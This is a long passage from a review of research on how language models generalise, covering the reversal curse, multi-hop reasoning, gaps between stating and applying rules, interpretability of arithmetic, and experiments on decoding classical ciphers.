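Current models still show the reversal curse, but much less than earlier models did. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then having it complete the sentence or answer a question. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet without a chain of thought, these two models did not reliably answer ordinary questions on a quarter to a third of the facts.

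GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the direction of the original text, and 74% when asked in reverse. A chain of thought narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. When the question came with a list of possible answers, most models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer unaided. The failure was nearly total in small models but had become a modest weakness by GPT-5, released in August 2025. One likely reason is that many facts appear on the web in both orders.

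Models have also struggled to classify and compare facts they can recall. GPT-4 could recall the birth dates of 99% of 4,779 celebrities, but it was right only 50.7% of the time when it had to answer immediately whether someone's birth month was even. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed on such questions in October 2024, and that Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 failed on the same examples.

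More recent models can often combine facts without a chain of thought. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models directly answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall the age and then name the element with that atomic number, without writing down any steps. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that link two facts and 34% of those that link three. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, correctly answered 31% and 7%.

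GPT-6 Astra does considerably better than its predecessors. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts and confirms that neither model used reasoning tokens. One question asks the model to identify the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

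This was an informal test, and these questions are among the seven that Subramani chose as most instructive. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra probably hadn't seen those before. The Belgrade question also requires recalling a fact and silently applying a simple function to it, the kind of step the small models failed at. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from looping, where a single pass runs through some layers more than once, giving the model several chances to look up a stored fact.

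Invented facts may be unusually hard to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o learned invented facts through extra training. They could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not with another invented one. The reason may be that a real fact can appear in thousands of documents in many forms, while an invented one appears in a few similar sentences.

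Experiments with small models are good evidence about causes because researchers control all of the model's training text and can change one feature of it to see what happens. The biography experiments also correctly predicted which questions would be hard for larger models and that writing the facts down would help, but they were poor at predicting how large the effect would be in those models and how long it would last.

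### Correct explanations and wrong answers

Models can also state a general rule correctly and then break it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude answered that 9.11 is larger and that 9.11 − 9.9 is 0.21. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, Claude said to align the decimal points and compare digits from left to right. It used the same two numbers as an example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater. GPT-4o also explained the method correctly but got the comparison wrong.

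A single conversation doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it rules out ignorance of the rule as the cause. Zhang suggests that models associate "9.11" with other contexts, such as dates and software versions, in which 9.11 does come after 9.9. As evidence, Zhang had Llama 2, an older open model, continue the phrase "9.11 is a". Its likely continuations included "day", "remembrance" and "tragedy", while those for "9.9 is a" included "number" and "decimal".

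Zhang goes further and argues that the transformer's design makes reliable calculation impossible. Zhang's evidence includes a map of Llama 2's internal representations, in which explanations of arithmetic and worked sums form separate clusters. But these are very different kinds of text and would probably form separate clusters whether or not the model used one to guide the other. Zhang also says that multiplication lies outside TC0, but theorists have known since the 1980s that threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply. Comparing two decimals is easier than multiplying, so there is no theoretical reason here to expect a transformer to fail at it.

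#### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured, on a larger scale, the gap between explaining a concept and applying it. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few typical ways, so a student who defines a haiku correctly can usually recognise one too. A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, so the same exam could be misleading.

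They define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of test items such that any human interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. A model with interpretation $f$ has potemkin understanding if $f(x)=f^*(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$ but $f\neq f^*$. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

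The main experiment used a single definition to test whether a model knew a concept. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

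The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues calculated a "potemkin rate" based on how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly. The overall rate was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate for producing examples, at 0.23, and Qwen2-VL had the highest, at 0.62.

A model that guesses will judge half of the examples correctly, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for judging to make 1 stand for guessing. The reported rate of 55% therefore means that the models judged about 28% of the examples wrongly. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that the doubling makes the results harder to interpret. It then mistakenly halves all the rates in the table, although the paper had doubled only those for judging. The error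 rates for producing and editing examples really were about 40%.

A more serious objection in the post is that no people took the test. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so some gap is normal. Without a human score, nobody can say how unusual the models' gap is. Another concern is that some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because the psychology examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled the biases in them. The post's conclusion is nevertheless that the results are some evidence that models generalise poorly.

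Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers were consistent. Each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged which it was. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its earlier answer about 32% of the time. The rate was only about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so this kind of inconsistency was nearly absent from some models by early 2025.

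In a different test, models wrote their own follow-up questions to exam questions, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grade was wrong about a third of the time. Claude once correctly answered that two people were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds, since a model may also fail to notice a wrong answer. But the true rate might be lower, because a badly worded question could lead a model to disagree with itself even if it understood the concept.

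#### Stating a rule and acting on it in 2026

Tests from 2026 still show a gap between knowing a rule and using it, though its size depends heavily on whether the model can reason first. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether given cases satisfy a rule with how well they list the cases that do. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one type of rule. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower, and both had a large gap on rules about code. With reasoning switched on, the gap closed wherever a model could work through the rule step by step.

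Acting on a rule over several turns adds difficulty. In the text game *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a model must work out a hidden rule and then either state the solution in one reply or carry it out. On tasks that involve a procedure, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher when it only had to state the solution.

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested stronger agents on computer and robot tasks with arbitrary rules, such as an odd way of formatting a notice or an unusual order for stacking blocks. The agent learned the rule from a text or a video and, in the main comparison, answered a multiple-choice question about it before acting. After watching videos of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra identified the rule 97.3% of the time but completed only 57.7% of the runs. On tasks with a simulated robot, it identified the rule 98.0% of the time and completed 19.6% of the runs.

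Much of this gap may have little to do with the rules. A robot task also requires precise arm movements, and a hard computer task requires many steps across several applications. On easy computer tasks, where the agent only had to apply the rule to a few items in one application, Astra succeeded 88.9% of the time. Comparing the three versions of each task gives better evidence of the rules' effect, because the versions share a goal and starting point and differ only in the rule. Astra completed 75.7% of the computer tasks under one set of rules and 48.6% under each of the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that some rules depart further from what the agent would do by default. Some rules may also be harder to carry out, so these results don't fully isolate the effect of default behavior.

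### Two sliding-tile puzzles

A model may also fail to use a suitable method that it knows. Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, gave several models a three-by-three board with six labelled pieces and three empty squares, and asked them to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a long solution in which one piece moved into an occupied square and others vanished and reappeared. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, although an online solver found a solution in 15.

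Sotala then described a sliding puzzle with three empty squares, without giving a position, and asked how to find the shortest solution. Claude named an algorithm. When Sotala gave it the original position in the next message, Claude wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution.

The question about method led Claude both to choose an algorithm and to leave the individual moves to a computer. The case shows that Claude had failed to use a method it knew, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude could have followed that method by hand. A single conversation also can't show how reliably the question helps. Sotala expects training on such puzzles to easily fix the failures, and so would not count a later model's success on them as evidence of better generalisation. Testing Sotala's view would therefore require new puzzles unlike anything in the model's training.

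Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, removed the uncertainty about training by training a small model only on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a string of symbols, with 16 for the starting board and one for each move, and had a program solve a million random boards. The model learned to predict the next symbol in these solutions.

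The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it made exactly the moves the teaching program would have made. It couldn't have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few unnecessary moves and lost by trying to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its opening mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

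Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so probably none of the million training puzzles started that close. Every training solution does pass through a board one move from the end, and the model almost always makes that last move correctly, but it fails when a puzzle starts from the same board. Its skill therefore depends on how it reached the board, much as a model with the reversal curse can recall a fact in only one direction.

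The experiment shows that a model can pass thousands of random tests without learning the rule that a person would infer from its success. It doesn't show that a large model would fail on the same board, because Bhatia's model had never read the rules or an explanation of the goal and had no way to check a move before making it.

### How models add two numbers

In all of these experiments, researchers infer what a model is doing from its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked inside the network of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network from units that each respond to a recognisable pattern, such as numbers that end in 6. They then traced which units influenced the answer to a given prompt, and tested the result by suppressing or swapping the corresponding patterns in the original model.

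Researchers found that a model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as about 92. The other uses only the final digits and the stored fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

This method can give exact sums without carrying digits. There are only 100 ordered pairs of final digits, so the model can store the result for each one. The estimate then only has to be within five of the true sum to determine the remaining digits. A larger error would typically make the answer wrong by ten. The stored results are also more general than a memorised list of sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same unit for 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the publication year of a journal from its volume number.

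When asked how it had got 95, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Claude presumably learned to describe this school method from human explanations, whereas it learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. So it knew the standard procedure but got the right answer without using it. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence of what it did, even when the method it describes is valid and its answer is correct.

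The tracing isolates the causes of one answer far better than a test score can, but it covers few cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answered the sum immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write out the digits and carries.

Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with open models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They looked for the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in two versions of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J. Many of these neurons follow simple rules of thumb. For example, one might respond when a number lies in a certain range and raise the probability of a matching set of answers. No single neuron finds the right answer, but many of them together raise its probability. These rules combined accounted for most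 of the models' accuracy, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of a general algorithm like the one taught in schools.

Their finding describes what four models learned from ordinary text when they had to answer in a single pass. Zhang takes it as support for the broader claim that transformers can't calculate reliably. Bhatia's puzzle solver also learned only from examples, and it was nearly perfect on the kind of problem it was trained on. Rules of thumb can be just as accurate on familiar sums, but they may not work on unfamiliar ones.

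## Experiments with classical ciphers

Classical ciphers are a good test of how much a model's skill depends on familiar material, because researchers can make a message more or less familiar without changing the procedure for decoding it. The method for undoing a shift of 13 letters also works for a shift of 12, and it works as well on gibberish as on a famous quotation. Yet the models of 2023 to 2025 did far better on common ciphers and ordinary sentences. Their errors are still good evidence of how training on ordinary text can interfere with an exact procedure, though their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

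### Ciphers, letters and tokens

Julius Caesar used a shift cipher that moved each letter three places forward in the alphabet, with A following Z. To decode FDW with that shift, the reader moves each letter back three places:

- F moves back past E and D to C.
- D moves back past C and B to A.
- W moves back past V and U to T.

The message is CAT. Other classical ciphers treat the same word differently:

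| Cipher | Rule | CAT becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 | Move each letter three places forward | FDW |
| Atbash | Swap A with Z, B with Y and so on | XZG |
| Vigenère, with the key DOG | Move each letter by an amount that the key sets | FOZ |
| Transposition | Keep the letters but change their order, for example by reversing them | TAC |

In a shift or Atbash cipher, a given letter always has the same replacement. In a Vigenère cipher, the replacement also depends on the letter's position. The key DOG moves the first letter 3 places, the second 14 and the third 6, then repeats, so the decoder has to keep track of its place in the key.

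Tokens make all of this harder for a language model. GPT-4 reads the word "mariner" as two tokens, "mar" and "iner", and receives each as a number. The model can't tell from the number for "mar" that the token contains an R, so it has to learn the spelling of its tokens from its training text. To decode a message, it must recall the letters in each coded token, shift them, and find tokens that spell the result.

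Older models could produce these spellings, however. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words in *Embers of Autoregression*, and both models got more than 99% right. Tokenization may make every cipher harder, but it can't easily explain why a model decodes one shift well and fails on the next.

### Probable text and correct text

McCoy and colleagues argue that training on autoregression, another name for next-token prediction, affects how models do everything else, including tasks in which probability should play no part. They put the argument in terms of Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is looking for the output that maximises

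$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the coded message fits a given output. The second, the prior, is how probable that output would be as text if there were no coded message. Only one output fits a message in a known shift cipher, so the likelihood of every other output should be zero and the prior should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are never perfect. If it gives wrong answers a small likelihood, it can produce one that is much more probable as text than the right answer.

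One of the test sentences, coded with a shift of 13, was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word, "bjy", as "own", which would be "bja" in code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coded letters alone make "owl" 100 times as likely as "own" for a model, but that the model assigns "their own" 1,000 times the probability of "their owl". It will then favour "own" by ten to one. If more reliable decoding raised the first ratio to a million, the model would favour "owl" by a thousand to one with the same prior. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's behaviour should show this pattern, not that the network calculates the two factors separately.

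If the argument is right, models should do better when the correct answer is probable text. They should also do better on common tasks, because a model that has seen many examples of a task can estimate the likelihood more accurately.

To test the first prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less probable versions of each. For the first, they replaced some words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. For the second, they shuffled the words of the first version. The prompt stated the shift and gave an example. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

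For the second prediction, they tested the original sentences with all 25 shifts. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these shifts and less than 3% on every other shift. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who can count back one letter or three can also count back two, so GPT-4 was not applying a general method.

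How often each shift appeared in the web text doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy. A shift of 13 was by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from the web text. They also could not rule out that small shifts are easier.

Sorting provides a useful check. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. For numbers, people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

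*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Gemini failed on all the shift ciphers, but every other model did notably well at a shift of 13. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it seems to have learned a more general method than GPT-4 had.

#### Answers that drift into familiar phrases

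The wrong answers also fit the argument. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.4 single-character changes. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and GPT-4 often produced well-known sayings. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another as a variation on "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". If a model can get almost nothing from the coded message, its answer depends almost entirely on its prior, which gives famous lines a high probability.

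Some errors can be explained by word probability only if the prompt is taken into account. GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 2 as "This decryption was engineered" instead of "This decision was influenced". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but the prompt was about decoding ciphers, which made it more likely. McCoy and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate the instructions from the message.

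Familiar inputs helped much less than familiar outputs. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences instead of decoding them, it succeeded on 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones. Familiar inputs made a large difference on only one task, giving the birth dates of public figures. A model can recall a birth date only if it has learned the date, and it has more chances to learn facts about people who are often in the news. The answer to a cipher, by contrast, follows from the rule however rare the message is.

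The models had to answer immediately in these experiments, so the results could not show their best performance. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others. Letting GPT-4 write out its steps raised its scores considerably, though the same pattern remained. The researchers also found informally that GPT-4 did much better when it could run code. Nobody gave the same tests to people, who would probably also find a garbled sentence harder to decode than a normal one.

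#### The same tests on o1

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team repeated some of the tests on an early version of the reasoning model o1. On the shift cipher, o1 scored 92% when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable, both far above GPT-4's scores. But o1's two scores differed by 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4, so reasoning made the model more accurate without making it less sensitive to probability.

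Task rarity had a much weaker effect. When the answers were ordinary sentences, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13. It did better with the more common shift of 13 only when the sentences were less probable. Sorting showed a similar pattern. o1 scored similarly on alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order until McCoy and colleagues made the lists harder by choosing words that all began with "i", and then it did better with alphabetical order.

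Even where accuracy was the same, o1 used far more tokens to decode a shift of 12 than a shift of 13. It also used far more to form an acronym from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it scored 99.9% on one task and 100% on the other. A rare task can therefore be harder for a model without causing more errors. When a newer model scores perfectly on both the common and rare versions of a task, the length of its reasoning may still show a difference in difficulty.

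### Separating probability, memory and slips

A model might do well with a shift of 1 because it has seen many examples or because it only has to count one letter. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the circular alphabet to separate these explanations. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so if the model counts in the shorter direction, a shift of 13 takes the most counting. It is also the most common shift.

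They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B single words of seven letters and asked them to decode one letter at a time, writing down each result. The words ranged from common ones, such as "mariner" and "shrines", to nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw". Different ways of solving the task should give different results:

- Applying the rule exactly would give a score of 100% for every shift.
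- Making occasional slips while counting would lower the score as the shift grew towards 13, then raise it again towards 25.
- Relying on memory would give the best scores for the shifts that are common online, especially 13.
- Favouring probable text would give higher scores on common words than on nonsense.

The models showed no sign of exact reasoning. Their accuracy fell as the shift grew and then recovered, with a spike at 13, and they decoded common words more accurately throughout. A statistical analysis of GPT-4's answers confirmed that the size of the shift, the special case of 13, and the probability of the word all affected accuracy. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable.

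Some of the errors were systematic. The quickest way to decode a shift of 22 is to move each letter forward four places. GPT-4 often did this, but it also often moved them back four places, apparently confusing the two directions.

The letters that GPT-4 wrote as intermediate steps show how much it depended on probability and memory. The table gives the number of words, out of 100, for each combination of intermediate steps and final answer.

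| Words and shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Nonsense, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For common words with a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote all seven letters correctly only 16 times but gave the right answer 70 times. In most of its successes, it got at least one letter wrong and then still gave the right word. Grading only the answers would therefore greatly overestimate how well it carried out the procedure.

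The same tendency caused errors on nonsense strings. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote the correct letters for 21 strings and then answered 14 of them wrong. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that correctly works out S, T, A and Z and then answers STAY. GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps on nonsense strings much more often at a shift of 13 than at 4, which suggests that it could sometimes decode the familiar cipher without relying on the letters it had written.

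GPT-4 still needed to write out each letter as it decoded a shift cipher. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps, which was zero for most shifts.

#### The same task with numbers

Prabhakar and colleagues also replaced the letters with numbers. If A is 0 and Z is 25, CAT is the sequence 2, 0, 19, and a shift of 3 turns it into 5, 3, 22. Decoding means subtracting 3 from each number and adding 26 if the result is negative. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on this version when given the formula and an example, whereas it had averaged 32% when writing out the steps with letters.

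GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic and repeat it seven times without error. The comparison doesn't show why letters were harder, because the numerical version removes several possible causes at once. The model no longer has to remember the order of the alphabet or combine letters into tokens, and no familiar word can bias its answer. An intermediate version narrowed the causes slightly by keeping the letters but supplying their positions in the alphabet and having GPT-4 convert them to numbers and back. GPT-4 did better than with letters alone, but it was still most accurate at a shift of 13, so giving it the alphabet and the formula did not remove the influence of memory.

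#### A correct table and a wrong answer

GPT-4o had similar problems when Musawi and Lu (2025) tested it in December 2024 for *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. They used 25 English texts and 25 made of nonsense words. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it decoded all of the English texts with a shift of 3 and 68% with a shift of 9, but only 28% and 32% of the nonsense texts.

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap between English and nonsense mainly to contamination, meaning that the training data contained coded versions of common words. That may well be true for a shift of 3. It is less convincing for a shift of 9, which is rare online, because performance on English was still about twice as good as on nonsense. A preference for probable text would produce a gap at every shift.

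In another version, GPT-4o first had to write a table that matched each letter with its replacement, then use it to encode or decode the text. Its tables were all correct, but it got only 80% of the English texts right with a shift of 3, 10% with a shift of 6 and 2% with a shift of 9. GPT-4o therefore often failed to apply a rule that it had just written out in full. The experiments on decimals and literary concepts found similar gaps between stating a rule and following it, but the cipher rule is so simple that the right answer is not open to dispute.

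### When the model must work out the rule

All of these experiments gave the shift in the prompt. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) instead gave each model three messages with their coded versions and asked it to decode a fourth. The model had to infer the rule, and any key, before applying it. The test uses 262 invented messages about subjects such as passports and bank accounts, each coded with nine ciphers, for a total of 2,358 problems. An answer counts as correct only if every character matches.

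Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, at 45.14%, followed by o1 at 40.59%. The table gives percentages for four of the models. Polybius replaces each letter with its row and column in a grid. The swapped pairs cipher exchanges neighbouring characters, and WordShift rotates the letters within each word, so that "April" becomes "ilApr". Li and colleagues designed the last three ciphers.

| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
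|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13 | 83 | 60 | 73 | 38 |
| Atbash | 75 | 79 | 59 | 3 |
| Polybius | 73 | 79 | 44 | under 1 |
| Vigenère | 2 | 7 | under 1 | 1 |
| Reversal | 64 | 15 | 11 | 25 |
| Swapped pairs | 7 | 32 | under 1 | 2 |
| DualAvgCode | 5 | 50 | 24 | 0 |
| ParityShift | 58 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| WordShift | 39 | 30 | 8 | 8 |

No model solved the Vigenère cipher, even though the examples contained enough information to do so. If CAT became FOZ, for example, subtracting CAT from FOZ letter by letter gives the key, DOG. The decoder then has to shift each letter by the right amount while keeping track of its position in the key.

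Reversal is much simpler, yet o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored below GPT-4o on it. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often failed on easy problems, and suggested that the models overanalysed them. o1 did best relative to the other models on DualAvgCode, which Li and colleagues based on a puzzle that OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1. That result could reflect better reasoning or more practice with such puzzles.

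Naming the cipher in the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score by about 32 percentage points and o1-mini's by 14, but Claude's by only 5. DeepSeek-R1 could evidently carry out some procedures that it had failed to identify. Identifying the cipher was a smaller part of the problem for Claude.

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) gave no examples in the main test of *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, so the model also had to recognise the cipher from the coded text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 98% of messages with a shift of 3 and 92% of those in Atbash, but 1% in Vigenère and none in rail fence, a transposition cipher in which the letters are written in a zigzag over several rows and then read row by row. Vigenère is a serious codebreaking problem without an example, so that result is weak evidence about how well Claude could follow the rule. GPT-4o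 decoded 66% with a shift of 3 and 12% in Atbash, which is less familiar but no more complicated to undo.

#### What exact scoring adds

Exact matching makes small error rates look dramatic. CipherBank's messages have an average length of 134 characters. By the compounding formula, a model that gets each character right 99% of the time would decode only about 26% of such messages perfectly:

$$0.99^{134}\approx 0.26.$$

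A model that decodes each character with 99.9% accuracy would get 87% of messages entirely right. Error rates of about 0.7% and 0.14% per character could therefore explain why GPT-4o scored 38% and Claude 83% on a shift of 13. A person could easily read either model's answers, but a single wrong digit in a passport number would still matter.

Comparing short and long messages tests whether independent slips cause the failures. The shorter messages in CipherBank average 70 characters and the longer ones 182. If each character carried the same small risk of error, a model that decoded 48% of the short messages would decode roughly 15% of the long ones. o1 fell only from 47.6% to 34.4%, and Claude from 48.7% to 47.9%. Averaging over easy and hard ciphers partly explains why the drops were smaller than predicted, but most of Claude's failures seem to have come from ciphers or passages that it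 couldn't handle at any length.

Some errors again came from guessing probable text. Li and colleagues noticed that models often replaced a word with a synonym, which no letter-by-letter method would do. They inserted noise into the 40 messages with the most predictable wording, to make them less predictable. Claude's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%. Both kinds of model also had particular trouble with names, which are hard to guess from context.

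### Letters and codes in 2026

Language models now have little difficulty with ordinary messages in common ciphers. In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chatbots a message encrypted with a Caesar shift of 13, without naming the cipher (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). The message asked the model to call the user Christopher if it understood. Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and OpenAI's Instant 5.2 all did so. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter stopped the chat.

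The DeepSeek model's written reasoning shows one way to keep probable text from causing errors. The model decoded the letters of a long word, suggested that the word was "UNDERSTAND", and then went through the letters again to check. GPT-4 in 2023, by contrast, often gave the probable text even when correct decoding would have produced something else.

Sweigart sent one short message in plain English, encrypted with the most common shift. GPT-4 could already decode about half of such sentences in 2023, and o1 could decode more than 90% in 2024. Success on this message is weak evidence that a model can handle harder cases, such as rare shifts, improbable wording and long messages. There is some reason to expect large improvements on those too, since GPT-5 correctly answered almost all of *ChessQA*'s questions about the rules of chess, which require the same kind of exactness.

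*SyntaxBench* (October 2026) comes closer to testing this. It compares how well models handle letters in English words and in random strings of the same length. Several models were nearly perfect at a simple letter-finding task and did well at recognising palindromes. Results varied widely on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. Every model scored close to the minimum on another task, index_to_span. Larger models did better overall, but none solved the whole test. A model that can decode a cipher may therefore still fail at another operation on the same letters.

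Tokens are part of the reason, at least in models built for research. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models that read tokens with models that read bytes, which for English text means one character at a time. In one pair, one model spelled 51.7% of ordinary words correctly and the other 99.8%, while both spelled about 99% of random strings correctly. The weaker speller almost certainly reads tokens, because it did well on random strings, which split into very short tokens that hide few letters.

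But access to the letters isn't enough for every task. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling information to the tokens a model receives, which made the model better at finding the letter at a given position. It still scored 0% at spelling words backwards, the same as a model without the added information. Both models usually wrote the word forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". McCoy and colleagues' argument would predict this error, since "wheat" is far more probable as text.

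Models still struggled to work out unknown rules in 2026. *Rashid* (2026) tested whether a model could identify the language of a text, work out the cipher and decode it when each letter had been replaced according to an arbitrary table. The model consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, and its decoded texts barely resembled the originals, even when it had guessed the language correctly. This task is much harder than solving a shift cipher, which has only 25 possible keys, but the preference for English is another case of a model falling back on what is common in its training text.

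*Visual Cipher Bench* (November 2026) tests agents on long visual puzzles, so its scores aren't comparable with those on written ciphers. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 26.7% of the 40 tasks. That model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks involving moving and simulating shapes, but no model exceeded 13.3% in any of the other three categories.

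## Experiments on long sequences of simple steps

Decoding a shift cipher takes many steps, but a mistake in one letter leaves the others intact. In long multiplication, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and keeping a running total, each step builds on earlier results, so one mistake can affect later steps. Researchers can make these tasks longer without making any single step harder, which helps them tell whether a model fails because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes mistakes while doing it.

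### Multiplying long numbers

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) helped make long multiplication a standard test and argued that compounding errors were one reason models fail on long problems.

By 2025, a model's accuracy depended heavily on whether it could reason before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

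| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
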